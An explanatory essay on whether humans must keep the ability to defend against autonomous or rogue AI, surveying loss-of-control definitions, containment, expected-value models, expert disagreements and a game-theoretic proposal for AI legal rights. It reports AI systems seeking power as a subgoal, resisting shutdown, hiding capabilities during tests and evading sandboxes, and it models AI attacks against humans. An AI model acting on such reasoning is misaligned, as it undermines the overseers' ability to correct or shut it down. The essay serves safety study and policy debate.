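# Whether humans must keep the ability to defend themselves against autonomous AI, and what that defence would require

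## What does it mean for humans to be able to defend themselves against AI?

Defence against AI is the ability of people and institutions to withstand artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act autonomously against them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) traces the worry about such systems to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good also raised it in the early decades of computing. Lawmakers now address it too. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI to identify and report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control, according to a study by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In the European Union, the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI requires developers to assess four systemic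 risks, and loss of control is among them.

Most research on the subject concerns prevention. Gruetzemacher observes that very little of it covers what people could do once an AI system operates outside their control.

### Autonomous AI, rogue AI and loss of control

An AI system is autonomous if it pursues goals over many steps and acts on other systems without a human approving each step. An example is a program that is told to cut a company's computing bill and spends the night moving files, closing accounts and writing to suppliers, unlike a chatbot that answers a single question. The goal may come entirely from a human. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (May 2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points out that the system still has to form its own subgoals to reach that goal, and that gaining the ability to understand and control its surroundings is a useful subgoal for almost any purpose.

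A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. Bengio's broader term, "potentially rogue AI", covers any autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity, including one built for that purpose. The narrower definition excludes a weapon that works as its owner intends. The people under attack may see little difference, but police can arrest the weapon's owner, whereas a rogue AI in the narrower sense has no owner who controls it.

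The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contains the definition of loss of control with the broadest backing. The report is a scientific assessment that drew on more than 100 experts and on nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It applies the term to scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Its glossary keeps an older wording, "no clear path to regaining control", which does not distinguish between these two cases.

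Gruetzemacher argues that when recovery is extremely costly, people need a plan for halting the system, removing it and rebuilding. If recovery is impossible, a response plan can't help, and only work done beforehand is useful. Impossible recovery includes both extinction and futures in which people survive but are permanently marginalised.

Whether defence is impossible or only extremely costly depends on the AI's surroundings as well as its abilities. Suppose a rogue AI runs in a single data centre. If an engineer can cut the building's electricity by hand, humans can stop the AI, though at great expense. If every switch is controlled only by software that the AI has taken over, the same AI may be impossible to dislodge. Gruetzemacher's main hope is that changes to infrastructure could move some scenarios from "impossible" to "extremely costly" without anyone having to outsmart the AI.

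Other definitions require less for control to count as lost. The EU Code, as worded in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not specify whether they can regain it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, cites a definition by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, under which control is lost when the operator can neither constrain the system nor return it to an earlier safe state. The paper notes that even a chatbot getting around one of its safety rules is technically a loss of control event.

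Stix and colleagues grade loss-of-control events on two scales, how many people an event harms and how badly, and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but stays below the threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, with human extinction as the model case. Bounded loss of control corresponds roughly to the "extremely costly" half of the Safety Report's definition. Strict loss of control is narrower than the "impossible" half because it excludes cases where humanity survives without power.

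People can also lose control without any rogue AI. Bengio and colleagues call the loss of control passive when people hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they can no longer steer the outcome, and active when the systems themselves undermine oversight. Gruetzemacher draws a similar line between adversarial incidents, in which an AI system works against human control, and accidental ones, such as many AI systems competing for electricity or money faster than anyone can intervene. Defence in the ordinary sense concerns the active and adversarial cases, because an accident does not adapt to the people trying to stop it.

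Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for an active case to occur: the AI system can undermine control, it has a propensity to do so, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) turns a similar idea into a scoring scheme. The scheme uses 29 evaluation tasks, condenses the results into one score each for misaligned motives, operational capabilities and weakened control, and multiplies the three scores. A score near zero on any one of them therefore pulls the total close to zero, however high the others are. Multiplying the scores is a modelling choice and does not prove that real risk behaves the same way.

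How close existing systems come to all this is a separate and contested question. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 experimental studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. The systems studied are at least a generation old.

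### Four ways to be safe

People can be safe from a powerful AI system for four different reasons. The system may have no goal that an attack would serve, because its developers have made its goals match what they or humanity intend (alignment). It may have goals of its own but gain more from peace than from conflict (safety through cooperation). It may stand to gain from an attack but be unable to carry one out (safety through defence). Finally, the system may never be built (prohibition).

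An AI system that runs a national power grid would forecast demand, set power stations' output, and open and close the breakers that connect cities to the network. Bengio and colleagues list energy grids among the critical settings where a failure of control would do the most harm.

If the system is aligned, it could black out the capital at any moment but never does, because it aims to keep the supply steady. Its operators could let it control every breaker. Under cooperation, the system has another aim, say getting more computing power for its own projects, and the operators provide this as long as it keeps the power on. An attack would end the arrangement. Under defence, the system may be hostile and try to seize the grid, but engineers have kept manual switches, physical limits that no software can override, and a second control room that the system cannot reach. The attack therefore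 fails, or the blackout lasts hours instead of months. Under prohibition, human dispatchers run the grid with conventional software because the law forbids building AI capable of threatening it.

These four kinds of safety depend on different things, so they fail in different ways. Alignment depends on the AI system's internal workings, which developers can only partly inspect. Cooperation depends on both sides continuing to find the terms worthwhile. Defence depends on switches, spare parts and trained staff, which people can test without knowing the system's goals. Prohibition depends on the behaviour of everyone else who might build such a system.

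They are also compatible. A government could reward an AI that runs the power grid for good service and still keep the manual switches. Uuk and colleagues argue that alignment is sufficient for control, because a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but not necessary, because safety measures might still contain a misaligned one.

### Control of a system and strength against it

Discussions of defence against AI often treat two abilities as one. One is keeping control of a particular AI system, so that its operators can direct it, correct it or switch it off. The other is keeping enough strength to resist a system that nobody controls any more.

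In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) find that most of the literature discusses only control over the AI system itself. They define control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably attain them. By that definition, a society is in control if it can feed itself, keep warm and govern itself as it chooses, even if it doesn't command every machine in its territory. It can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, if there is enough disruption.

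The grid shows that a country can lose either of the two abilities and keep the other. An operator might lose all command over its AI system on Monday and have the network running under manual control by Tuesday, in which case the country has lost control of the system but can still resist it. Now suppose that the system obeys every order for twenty years, while the last engineers who could run the grid by hand retire and the manual switches rust. The operator still has control, but if the system ever stops obeying, the country will have no way to resist it. Good behaviour by AI systems does not preserve the ability to resist them, and may well erode it, since maintaining unused switches costs money.

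### The parts of defensive capacity

Defensive capacity is the ability to detect, stop, survive and recover from hostile action by AI systems. Gruetzemacher's scheme has much the same parts and follows the usual stages of response to a computer break-in.

Detection means noticing that a system has left human control, and confirming this before anyone takes drastic measures. This may be hard. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous capabilities can stay hidden until after release. Gruetzemacher also warns that some incidents could unfold faster than people can reach a decision.

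Stopping an AI system takes two steps. Containment cuts the system off from the data centres, networks, power, factories and robots it needs to act. The system may survive containment, as long as it cannot operate freely. Neutralisation then removes it permanently. If the authorities restore the network while a dormant copy remains on a forgotten device, they will face the same threat again. Gruetzemacher also classes emergency measures by severity, and the most severe would shut down critical infrastructure.

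A society that switches off its own power or networks to stop an AI system must survive the damage from the shutdown as well as from the attack. Hospitals still need electricity, and food and medicine have to keep moving. This requires resilience, which Bengio and colleagues describe as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Resilience also affects the earlier stages of defence, because officials who expect a shutdown to kill large numbers of people will hesitate to order one. A country with good reserves can therefore stop a rogue AI sooner than a country without them.

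Recovering means restoring services and institutions. Gruetzemacher would judge it by its speed and by whether lawful government continues and humanity keeps its freedom to choose its future. Of the four parts, resilience and recovery have the longest history outside AI, especially in disaster planning. But Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well such measures would work against harms from AI.

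### Decisive strategic advantage, offence-defence balance and deterrence

Strategists have three older ideas for describing whether an attack is likely, and a small calculation shows how they fit together. Let *p* be the chance that an attack succeeds, *G* the attacker's gain if it does, *C* the attacker's loss if it fails, and *V* the value to the attacker of keeping the peace. An attacker that weighs its options in this way will strike only if

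*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *C* > *V*,

which is the same as saying that *p* must be greater than (*V* + *C*) / (*G* + *C*). With invented values of 100 for *G*, 50 for *C* and 20 for *V*, an attack pays once its chance of success passes about 47 per cent. If failure costs the attacker 100 instead of 50, the threshold rises to 60 per cent.

Deterrence prevents an attack by making the attacker's expected loss exceed its expected gain. In the calculation, this means raising *C*, or lowering *p* in a way the attacker can see. Gruetzemacher expects strong defences to deter a hostile AI system to some extent, because they would make its plans less certain. Deterrence works only on an attacker that weighs gains against losses and has something to lose, so it does not prevent accidents.

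The offence-defence balance describes whether attacking or defending is easier in a given domain for the same effort. In the calculation, it determines how much *p* changes when each side puts in a little more effort. The balance can differ between domains, such as computer security and biology, and a new tool can tip it either way. For example, software that finds flaws in code helps defenders repair them and intruders exploit them.

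A decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised in 2014, is a lead in power so large that its holder could dominate everyone else. For the holder, *p* is close to 1 and *C* hardly matters, because a punishment that follows only failure does little to deter someone who is almost certain to succeed. Peace then depends on what the holder values, *G* and *V*, and the other side's defences no longer affect the result.

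The same terms describe the four ways to be safe. Alignment takes away *G*, cooperation raises *V*, defence lowers *p*, and prohibition removes the attacker. Nobody can measure these quantities for a real AI system, and it may not reason this way.

### The dispute

Researchers disagree about how humanity should stay safe from AI, and some doubt that defence deserves much effort. Bengio is a prominent advocate of defence. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) says that beyond regulation "humanity needs a Plan B", and proposes a network of non-profit laboratories to develop safe AI systems that could counter rogue ones. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) counts loss of control to rogue AIs among three new kinds of catastrophic risk. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein favour cooperation, and propose giving AI systems legal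 rights, including rights to own property and make contracts, to keep the peace. A related view is that preparing for conflict with AI could itself cause it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, want an international ban on building AI that surpasses humans. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, as summarised by Chin and colleagues, sees the central task as aligning machines' objectives with human values. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, rejects the alarm, and publicly disagreed in 2023 when the other two signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.

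## Why keep the strength to resist if AI systems may never turn hostile?

The case for defensive capacity is that people should keep it as insurance, even if they think AI systems are unlikely to turn hostile. AI may become able to overpower humanity, and nobody can yet verify what goals an AI system has. A defeat would be permanent, and strength that people have given up is hard to regain.

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio gives two reasons for having a "Plan B" beyond regulation. First, regulation will have gaps, because some countries will lack rules, companies and armies will skimp on safety when they compete, criminals will ignore the law, and governments may write the rules badly or too late. Second, the stakes are so high that he finds even "the tiniest probability of a major catastrophe" unacceptable. In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, published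 on his website, he also asks whether there should be a plan B even if such an event were improbable.

### The argument, premise by premise

Many AI researchers accept the premise about capability, including some who reject the conclusion. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio reasons that brains are biological machines, so computers could match them and would then have advantages that no brain has, such as the ability of copies of one system to pool what each has learned. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adds that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain.

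To gain power, though, an AI system would need access to machines, money or people as well as intelligence, and it would meet resistance. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent system would have a decisive strategic advantage if progress were very fast. He does not think this is obvious, because somewhat weaker AI systems would already have changed the world by then, and rival developers would be close behind. The premise is therefore only that AI may become able to overpower humanity.

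The premise about goals concerns whether people can check what an AI system's goals are. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, explains in the magazine Persuasion (June 2026) that engineers train modern AI systems on enormous amounts of data rather than writing them line by line, and that the result is opaque even to its developers. He cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that people understand perhaps three per cent of what happens inside these systems. It is hard to see how anyone could measure that, but few researchers would claim a figure near a hundred. Good behaviour doesn't prove that a system's goals are safe, since a system that intended to turn on people later would have good reason to behave well first. A system could also be dangerous without malice. Bengio compares an AI system to a contractor who follows the letter of an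 agreement but violates its spirit, which can happen because nobody can write down everything they want.

A failure to resist hostile AI could be permanent. People usually make dangerous technologies safe by learning from accidents, which requires that someone survives with the power to change things. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, former British defence secretary Des Browne compares superintelligent AI with nuclear weapons. The world has avoided nuclear disaster for eighty years through statecraft and luck, sometimes by very narrow margins. But Browne expects superintelligent AI to be able to improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down, none of which a nuclear weapon can do. Dismantling defences that turn out to be needed is therefore a worse mistake than maintaining unneeded ones,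 because people can stop paying for defences at any time but may get no chance to rebuild them.

The claim that lost strength is hard to regain rests mostly on analogy. Skills and spare equipment decay, and a country that returned to human operators while its competitors kept using AI would bear costs that they avoid. There is also a political obstacle, because an AI system that ran banks, ports and ministries could influence whether it keeps running them. Bengio likens misaligned AI to corporations that lobby to change the laws meant to restrain them. Countries have rebuilt armies and industries that they had let decline, so the loss need not be permanent, but a country can rebuild only if no stronger party prevents it.

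Defensive capacity is closer to a sprinkler system than to insurance. Fire insurance only pays out after the house has burned, and after a final defeat nobody would be left to compensate. A sprinkler system also costs money every year, but it limits the damage if a fire starts.

### An AI system's motives and its options

People can make an AI system safer by shaping its motives or what it can do. Carlsmith calls these motivation control and option control in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025). He thinks researchers have focused too much on two extremes: an AI that people could trust with any amount of power, and controls that would contain even the most malicious AI. Human societies mostly rely on something in between. They prevent theft by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by fitting locks, and crime rates depend on both.

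His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under a false identity. Her decision depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. Her contentment, desire and fear correspond to *V*, *G* and *C* in the attacker's calculation described earlier. Her dislike of lying and stealing isn't in that calculation, but it matters because an AI system might also want power and still reject the means of getting it.

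A better lock can deter an employee from stealing without making her more honest. Carlsmith argues in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025) that imperfect restrictions can likewise change what even a superintelligence decides to do, without changing its values.

Neither scruples nor fear of failure would do much to restrain an AI system that had a decisive strategic advantage and many routes to a takeover, since it could pick a route to which it did not object. Even a slight preference for having taken over would then be enough. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI catastrophe assume this situation, and that people may well be able to avoid it. He is less hopeful about avoiding what he calls a "global vulnerability condition", in which humanity keeps its power only because its restrictions on AI systems work, or because the systems choose not to seize power. He regards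 this as the likely result of building superintelligent agents at all. If a society in that condition let its restrictions lapse, it would depend entirely on AI systems' motives, which it could not verify.

Bengio has worked both on defending against rogue AI and on preventing it. The laboratories he proposed in 2023 would limit what a rogue AI could achieve. LawZero, the non-profit he launched in June 2025 with $30 million, is trying to build AI that has no goals of its own. devby's *Doomsday averted* reports that a new technical direction has made him much more optimistic. But The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reports that he has also renewed his warning that machines could acquire "preservation goals" and threaten humanity within a decade.

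### A worked example

A small calculation shows what must be true for the insurance argument to succeed. The numbers are invented for illustration, and the letters have different meanings from those in the attacker's calculation. Let *p* be the chance that AI systems turn hostile. If they do, let *q*₀ be the chance that humans prevail without defences and *q*₁ the chance that they prevail with defences. The defences may themselves provoke hostility, so let *d* be the amount by which they raise *p*. Finally, let *L* be the loss if humans are defeated and *C* the cost of the defences.

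Without defences, the expected loss is *p* × (1 − *q*₀) × *L*. With them, it is (*p* + *d*) × (1 − *q*₁) × *L*, plus the cost *C*. Defences pay if the second total is smaller than the first, which is the same as saying that

*p* × (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *L* > *d* × (1 − *q*₁) × *L* + *C*.

Suppose that *p* is 0.05, *q*₀ is 0.1, *q*₁ is 0.4 and the defences are free. Without the defences, the chance of defeat is 4.5 per cent. With them, it falls to 3 per cent if they don't make hostility more likely. If they raise the chance of hostility from 5 to 7.5 per cent, the chance of defeat returns to 4.5 per cent, so the break-even value of *d* is 0.025.

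That value is exactly half of *p*, and remains so for any *p* if *q*₀ and *q*₁ do not change. If hostility is a hundred times less likely, free defences stop being worthwhile at a hundredth of the provocation. People who consider AI harmless therefore have more reason to worry about provoking it than people who expect an attack.

Cost matters in a similar way. If *d* is zero, the defences are worth up to 1.5 per cent of *L*. Suppose that *L* equals fifty years of world output, which is surely too low for human extinction. The defences would then be worth up to nine months of output. If *p* were a hundred times smaller, they would be worth up to a little under three days of output, which is still a large sum. But this reasoning needs a limit, because Bengio's refusal to accept the tiniest probability of catastrophe, taken literally, would justify unlimited spending against any disaster that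 someone can imagine. Pandemics and nuclear war also threaten enormous losses, and defences against them compete for the same money.

Nobody has measured *p*, and experts' guesses differ widely. Yann LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes extinction within a decade above 10 per cent (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton as calling 10 per cent within twenty years a reasonable number, and as saying on another occasion in 2024 that he thought the existential threat was above 50 per cent. These are estimates of the disaster itself, so they already combine the chance that AI turns hostile with the chance that humans fail to stop it. With *q*₀ at 0.1, an extinction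 risk of 10 per cent would imply a *p* of about 11 per cent.

People also disagree about whether *d* is positive or negative. If defences discourage an attack, *d* is negative, and they both make an attack less likely and reduce the harm if one comes. Some advocates of cooperation think *d* is large and positive, because preparing for conflict gives an AI system a reason to strike first. Carlsmith shares part of this concern. He observes that agents have the strongest incentives to use violence when their peaceful options are worst, and he is very wary of threatening AI systems with punishment. The reply is that *d* depends on the kind of defence, since a manual switch in a power station, for example, doesn't threaten an AI system that leaves the station alone.

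### Does a powerful AI need to want power?

LeCun's objection is that *p* is tiny. Its fullest early statement is Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay by LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent but cooperate closely without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Intelligence helps achieve goals but does not supply them. On their account, animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so AI can serve whatever goals people set. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly wrote in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) that visions of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

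LeCun also explains how he expects people to stay in charge. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he expects future systems to pursue set objectives within built-in guardrails, and compares the resulting risk to that of air travel. In the conversation with Manyika, he likens people and AI to a professor and a brilliant doctoral student, and says "we will still be their boss" even if the machines are cleverer. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that LeCun also argued in Seoul on 12 October that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so no system with superhuman powers will suddenly appear and rule humanity.

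The usual reply is that AI has no survival instinct but can still have a reason to avoid being switched off. A system told to keep a factory running, for example, cannot do so once someone has switched it off. Hinton argues in Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) that a sufficiently intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will realise that it needs to survive.

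The same article criticises a test that Hinton has cited as a sign that AI systems want to live. Researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, then let it read a message saying that its company was abandoning that aim and shutting it down. The message also described a way to escape. Since the researchers supplied the motive and the opportunity, the test is poor evidence of a survival instinct. It fits Hinton's subgoal argument better, because that argument requires only that the system have a goal that shutdown would prevent it from achieving. But few people tell an AI system to pursue a single goal at all costs.

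The subgoal argument shows only that an AI system would have *some* reason to seek power. As Carlsmith stresses, a system with some reason to go rogue may have stronger reasons not to. Its tasks may be too short for power to help, it may dislike the means it would have to use, or it may expect to fail. The argument therefore makes it harder to be confident that *p* is close to zero, but it does not show that *p* is large.

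LeCun's own explanations also give reasons for defence. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that he blames leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test AI, for this year's incidents of AI agents evading restrictions. He says in El Destape's *Está delirando* that the agents did what their designers had built them to do, and that better security could have prevented the incidents. If he is right, the problem was what the agents were able to do, and the remedy is better containment. Air travel, too, is safe partly because engineers fit backup systems they hope never to use. Gradual progress gives people time to build defences, but it also gives them time to become dependent on AI without noticing.

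Some defences would still be useful even if *p* were low. LeCun and Zador think people will almost certainly use AI as a weapon, and Franzen, who doubts the extinction scenario, worries more about humans using AI to oppress and kill one another. A power grid that can withstand attacks by a rogue AI can also withstand many of the attacks a hostile government might make using an AI it controls.

### Is defence against superintelligence hopeless?

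The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Yudkowsky and Soares, raises the opposite objection. Its researchers think *p* is high and *q*₁ hardly better than *q*₀. MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including scientific and military ones, and expects human extinction if anyone builds it with methods like today's. It reasons that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that such systems will pursue goals, that the goals will very probably be wrong, and that wrong goals combined with such ability would be lethal. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. If military ability grew that quickly, defences built a year earlier would offer very little protection.

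Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *p* is 0.9, *q*₀ is 0.01 and *q*₁ is 0.02. The defences double humanity's chance of prevailing, but they lower the chance of defeat by less than one percentage point. A ban that halved *p* would lower the chance of defeat by about 45 points. Anyone who believes numbers like these should put nearly all their effort into prohibition.

Browne, drawing on a career in defence policy, reaches the same conclusion. He argues that Britain's AI Security Institute, which researches AI and evaluates companies' models on a voluntary basis, could not protect the country from a superintelligent system, wherever in the world it was built. Miotti adds that governments could enforce a ban on building one. One company in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, a single Dutch company builds the machines needed to make them, and one American firm designs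 most of the leading chips. The data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible from space.

Prohibition can also fail. Miotti himself warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. If someone then broke the ban, the outcome would again depend on *q*. A ban would also have the gaps that Bengio expects in regulation. The two policies can be combined, and Browne lists Bengio among more than 800 public figures who have called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public consents.

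The value of *q*₁ also depends on which AI system humans face. Carlsmith shares much of the pessimism about full superintelligence, which could use strategies that people neither foresee nor recognise in progress. He recommends strong scepticism of any plan that relies on confining such a system without help from trustworthy AI. He is most hopeful about restricting earlier and weaker systems, whose work could help make later ones safe. On this view, even if only superintelligence can stop superintelligence, defence is very valuable against some earlier generations of AI, though perhaps of very little value after that.

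Supporters of prohibition have a strong objection that defences might make governments and companies feel safe enough to build systems they otherwise wouldn't. In the calculation, this false confidence would add to *p*, just as provocation does. An increase of just under one percentage point would cancel the whole benefit of defences with the pessimistic numbers above, as would an increase of 2.5 points with the numbers in the original example. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how capable the AI systems that people have to resist will be, and whether defences would tempt anyone to build more dangerous ones.

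### Prudence and right

So far, the claim that humans must keep their ability to resist has rested on prudence. People should pay for defences if the expected benefit exceeds the cost, and may stop if it no longer does. If prudence were the only reason for defences, people could dismantle them all once scientists proved that AI systems would never harm anyone.

Even if AI systems never turned hostile, a society that could not refuse their decisions would not govern itself, however good those decisions were. This follows from an old idea in political philosophy that a slave with a kind master is not free, because the master could change his mind and the slave could do nothing about it. Bengio writes that the balance between different risks and values is for humanity to decide, "not AI". Browne argues that all states would lose their sovereignty to a technology that no one can control.

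A related argument is that whoever builds an AI system that could overpower humanity exposes everyone to the risk, including people who never agreed to it. Franzen reports that when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives". Even if the public did agree, it would need the strength to resist in order to withdraw its agreement later, because otherwise a single vote would bind all later generations.

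Under the argument from right, people may depend on others as long as they can later withdraw. A small country that relies on an ally for protection can usually find another ally or rearm, and a patient who trusts a surgeon with their life can see a different doctor next time. One objection is that people often give up self-reliance in these ways, so forbidding a democratic public to trust AI similarly would itself restrict self-rule. But the argument rules out that trust only if the public could not withdraw it.

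It also limits what people may do in their own defence. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that some AI systems have moral standing, and if they do, a right to resist attack does not include a right to mistreat them. Bengio rejects the suggestion that a world dictatorship should watch every citizen to prevent rogue AI. He doubts it would even work, because such a government would focus on keeping power, which would harm human rights and lead it to neglect preventing AI catastrophes.

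## Could legal rights and trade make defence unnecessary?

Defences make an attack less likely to succeed, while trade could make an AI system less willing to attack because it would have something to lose. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), published in the Virginia Law Review, develops this idea in the most detail. It proposes that the law should let capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Corporations already have these rights almost everywhere, although they aren't human and pursue goals of their own. The proposal aims to protect people, so it doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious or deserve kindness.

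### The players and their payoffs

Salib and Goldstein model a game between two players, humans and AIs. The AI's goals conflict to some extent with human goals, it can anticipate what others will do, and it is moderately powerful, meaning its abilities are roughly human-level, give or take a wide margin. Such a system has some chance of escaping or ending human control, but all-out conflict could go badly for it. Humans don't need to bargain with weaker systems, because they can switch them off, and a system that could reliably overpower humanity might have no reason to bargain.

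Each player can attack or ignore the other. An AI attacks if it tries to stop humans from pursuing their goals, and humans attack if they shut the AI down, retrain it or take total control of it. Both sides have reason to make an attack permanent, since an opponent that survives can strike back. These are the payoffs, with the AI's first:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
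| **AI ignores** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for the AI whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 in peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

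The numbers are invented, but they follow from four assumptions: a successful attacker gains the resources its opponent would have used, attacks destroy resources, two attacks destroy more than one does, and attacking is better than being attacked.

Salib and Goldstein argue that present law gives humans and AI systems reason to attack each other, because it treats an AI system as its developer's property. A company has little reason to keep a system that shares 40 per cent of the company's goals if it could have one that shares 80 per cent. The law lets it delete or retrain the old system at will, and if the system resists, the police and perhaps the army will take the company's side. The AI therefore has reason to treat all of humanity as its opponent. The company benefits from replacing the system, but everyone shares the risk of retaliation.

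The result holds only if the AI minds being replaced. If it doesn't, it loses nothing by being shut down and has no reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation, including one in which each side would prefer peace if it could trust the other. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape, so their model shows what a remedy would have to overcome rather than how likely conflict is.

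### Why a right not to be harmed changes little

The obvious legal remedy is to punish AI systems that attack people. But an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to fear from a court. Another option is to protect AI systems from the worst treatment, much as animal cruelty laws protect animals, by forbidding companies to delete them or change their goals without consent. Companies could still make them work without pause. Salib and Goldstein give these payoffs for such a law, again with the AI's first:

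| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

An exploited AI now gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by rebelling, so it obeys. Humans get 3,500 by exploiting it and would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone. Peace lasts only while humans keep exploiting the AI, because if they left it alone, it could gain 5,000 by attacking.

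The peace is also fragile. It lasts only if the AI gets more than 1,000 from obeying and humans get more than 3,000 from exploiting it, which requires a total of more than 4,000. In the original game, a human attack on a peaceful AI yields 5,000, which is enough. If it yielded 3,999, no division would satisfy both sides, and they would fight.

The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise. Everything it gains under such a law comes at humans' expense, so humans would always be tempted to repeal it.

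### How contracts change the game

A contract can benefit both sides. Suppose a seller values some goods at 1, a buyer values them at 6, and they agree on a price of 3. Salib and Goldstein give each side a payoff of 3 if both are honest. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods and keeps the money gets 5, and the seller gets nothing. Both expect to be cheated, so neither trades and each gets 1. If the victim can sue, a cheater gets only 2, and honest trade becomes the best choice for both.

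Humans and an AI can't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But they could make smaller, ordinary bargains that courts could enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked, then make a similar deal the following month.

A successful attack is worth far more than one deal, but it ends all trade, which could otherwise continue indefinitely. After 1,667 rounds at 3 per round, each side has gained more from honest trade than the 5,000 it would get from an attack.

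An AI would need property rights, because contracts would be useless to it if anyone could confiscate its earnings. It would also need the right to sue for deliberate harm, because an offer from someone who could lawfully destroy it would be closer to a threat. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to copy themselves, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private. They make no firm recommendation about political rights.

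Even with these rights, both sides might still attack, because a side that expects to be attacked does better to fight. How much trust peace requires depends on the payoffs. If trade is worth *X* in total, the AI prefers peace when it thinks the chance that humans will also keep the peace is above 1,000 / (*X* − 4,000). If *X* is 5,001, which is only just better than attacking, the AI would have to be 99.9 per cent sure that humans will keep the peace. At 6,000 it would need to be 50 per cent sure, and at 10,000 about 17 per cent. Peace can therefore survive serious suspicion only if trade is much more profitable than war. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, partly because this would show that humans intend to cooperate.

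They leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and write that including it would generally just require more rounds. But if each round is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, even endless trade has a limited total value, equal to 3 divided by that fraction. The total exceeds 5,000 only if the fraction is below 0.06 per cent. With daily rounds, an AI could discount the future by almost 20 per cent a year and still prefer peace, but with yearly rounds, a discount of just over 0.06 per cent a year would make attack the better choice. A small chance in each round that trade will break down has the same effect as discounting.

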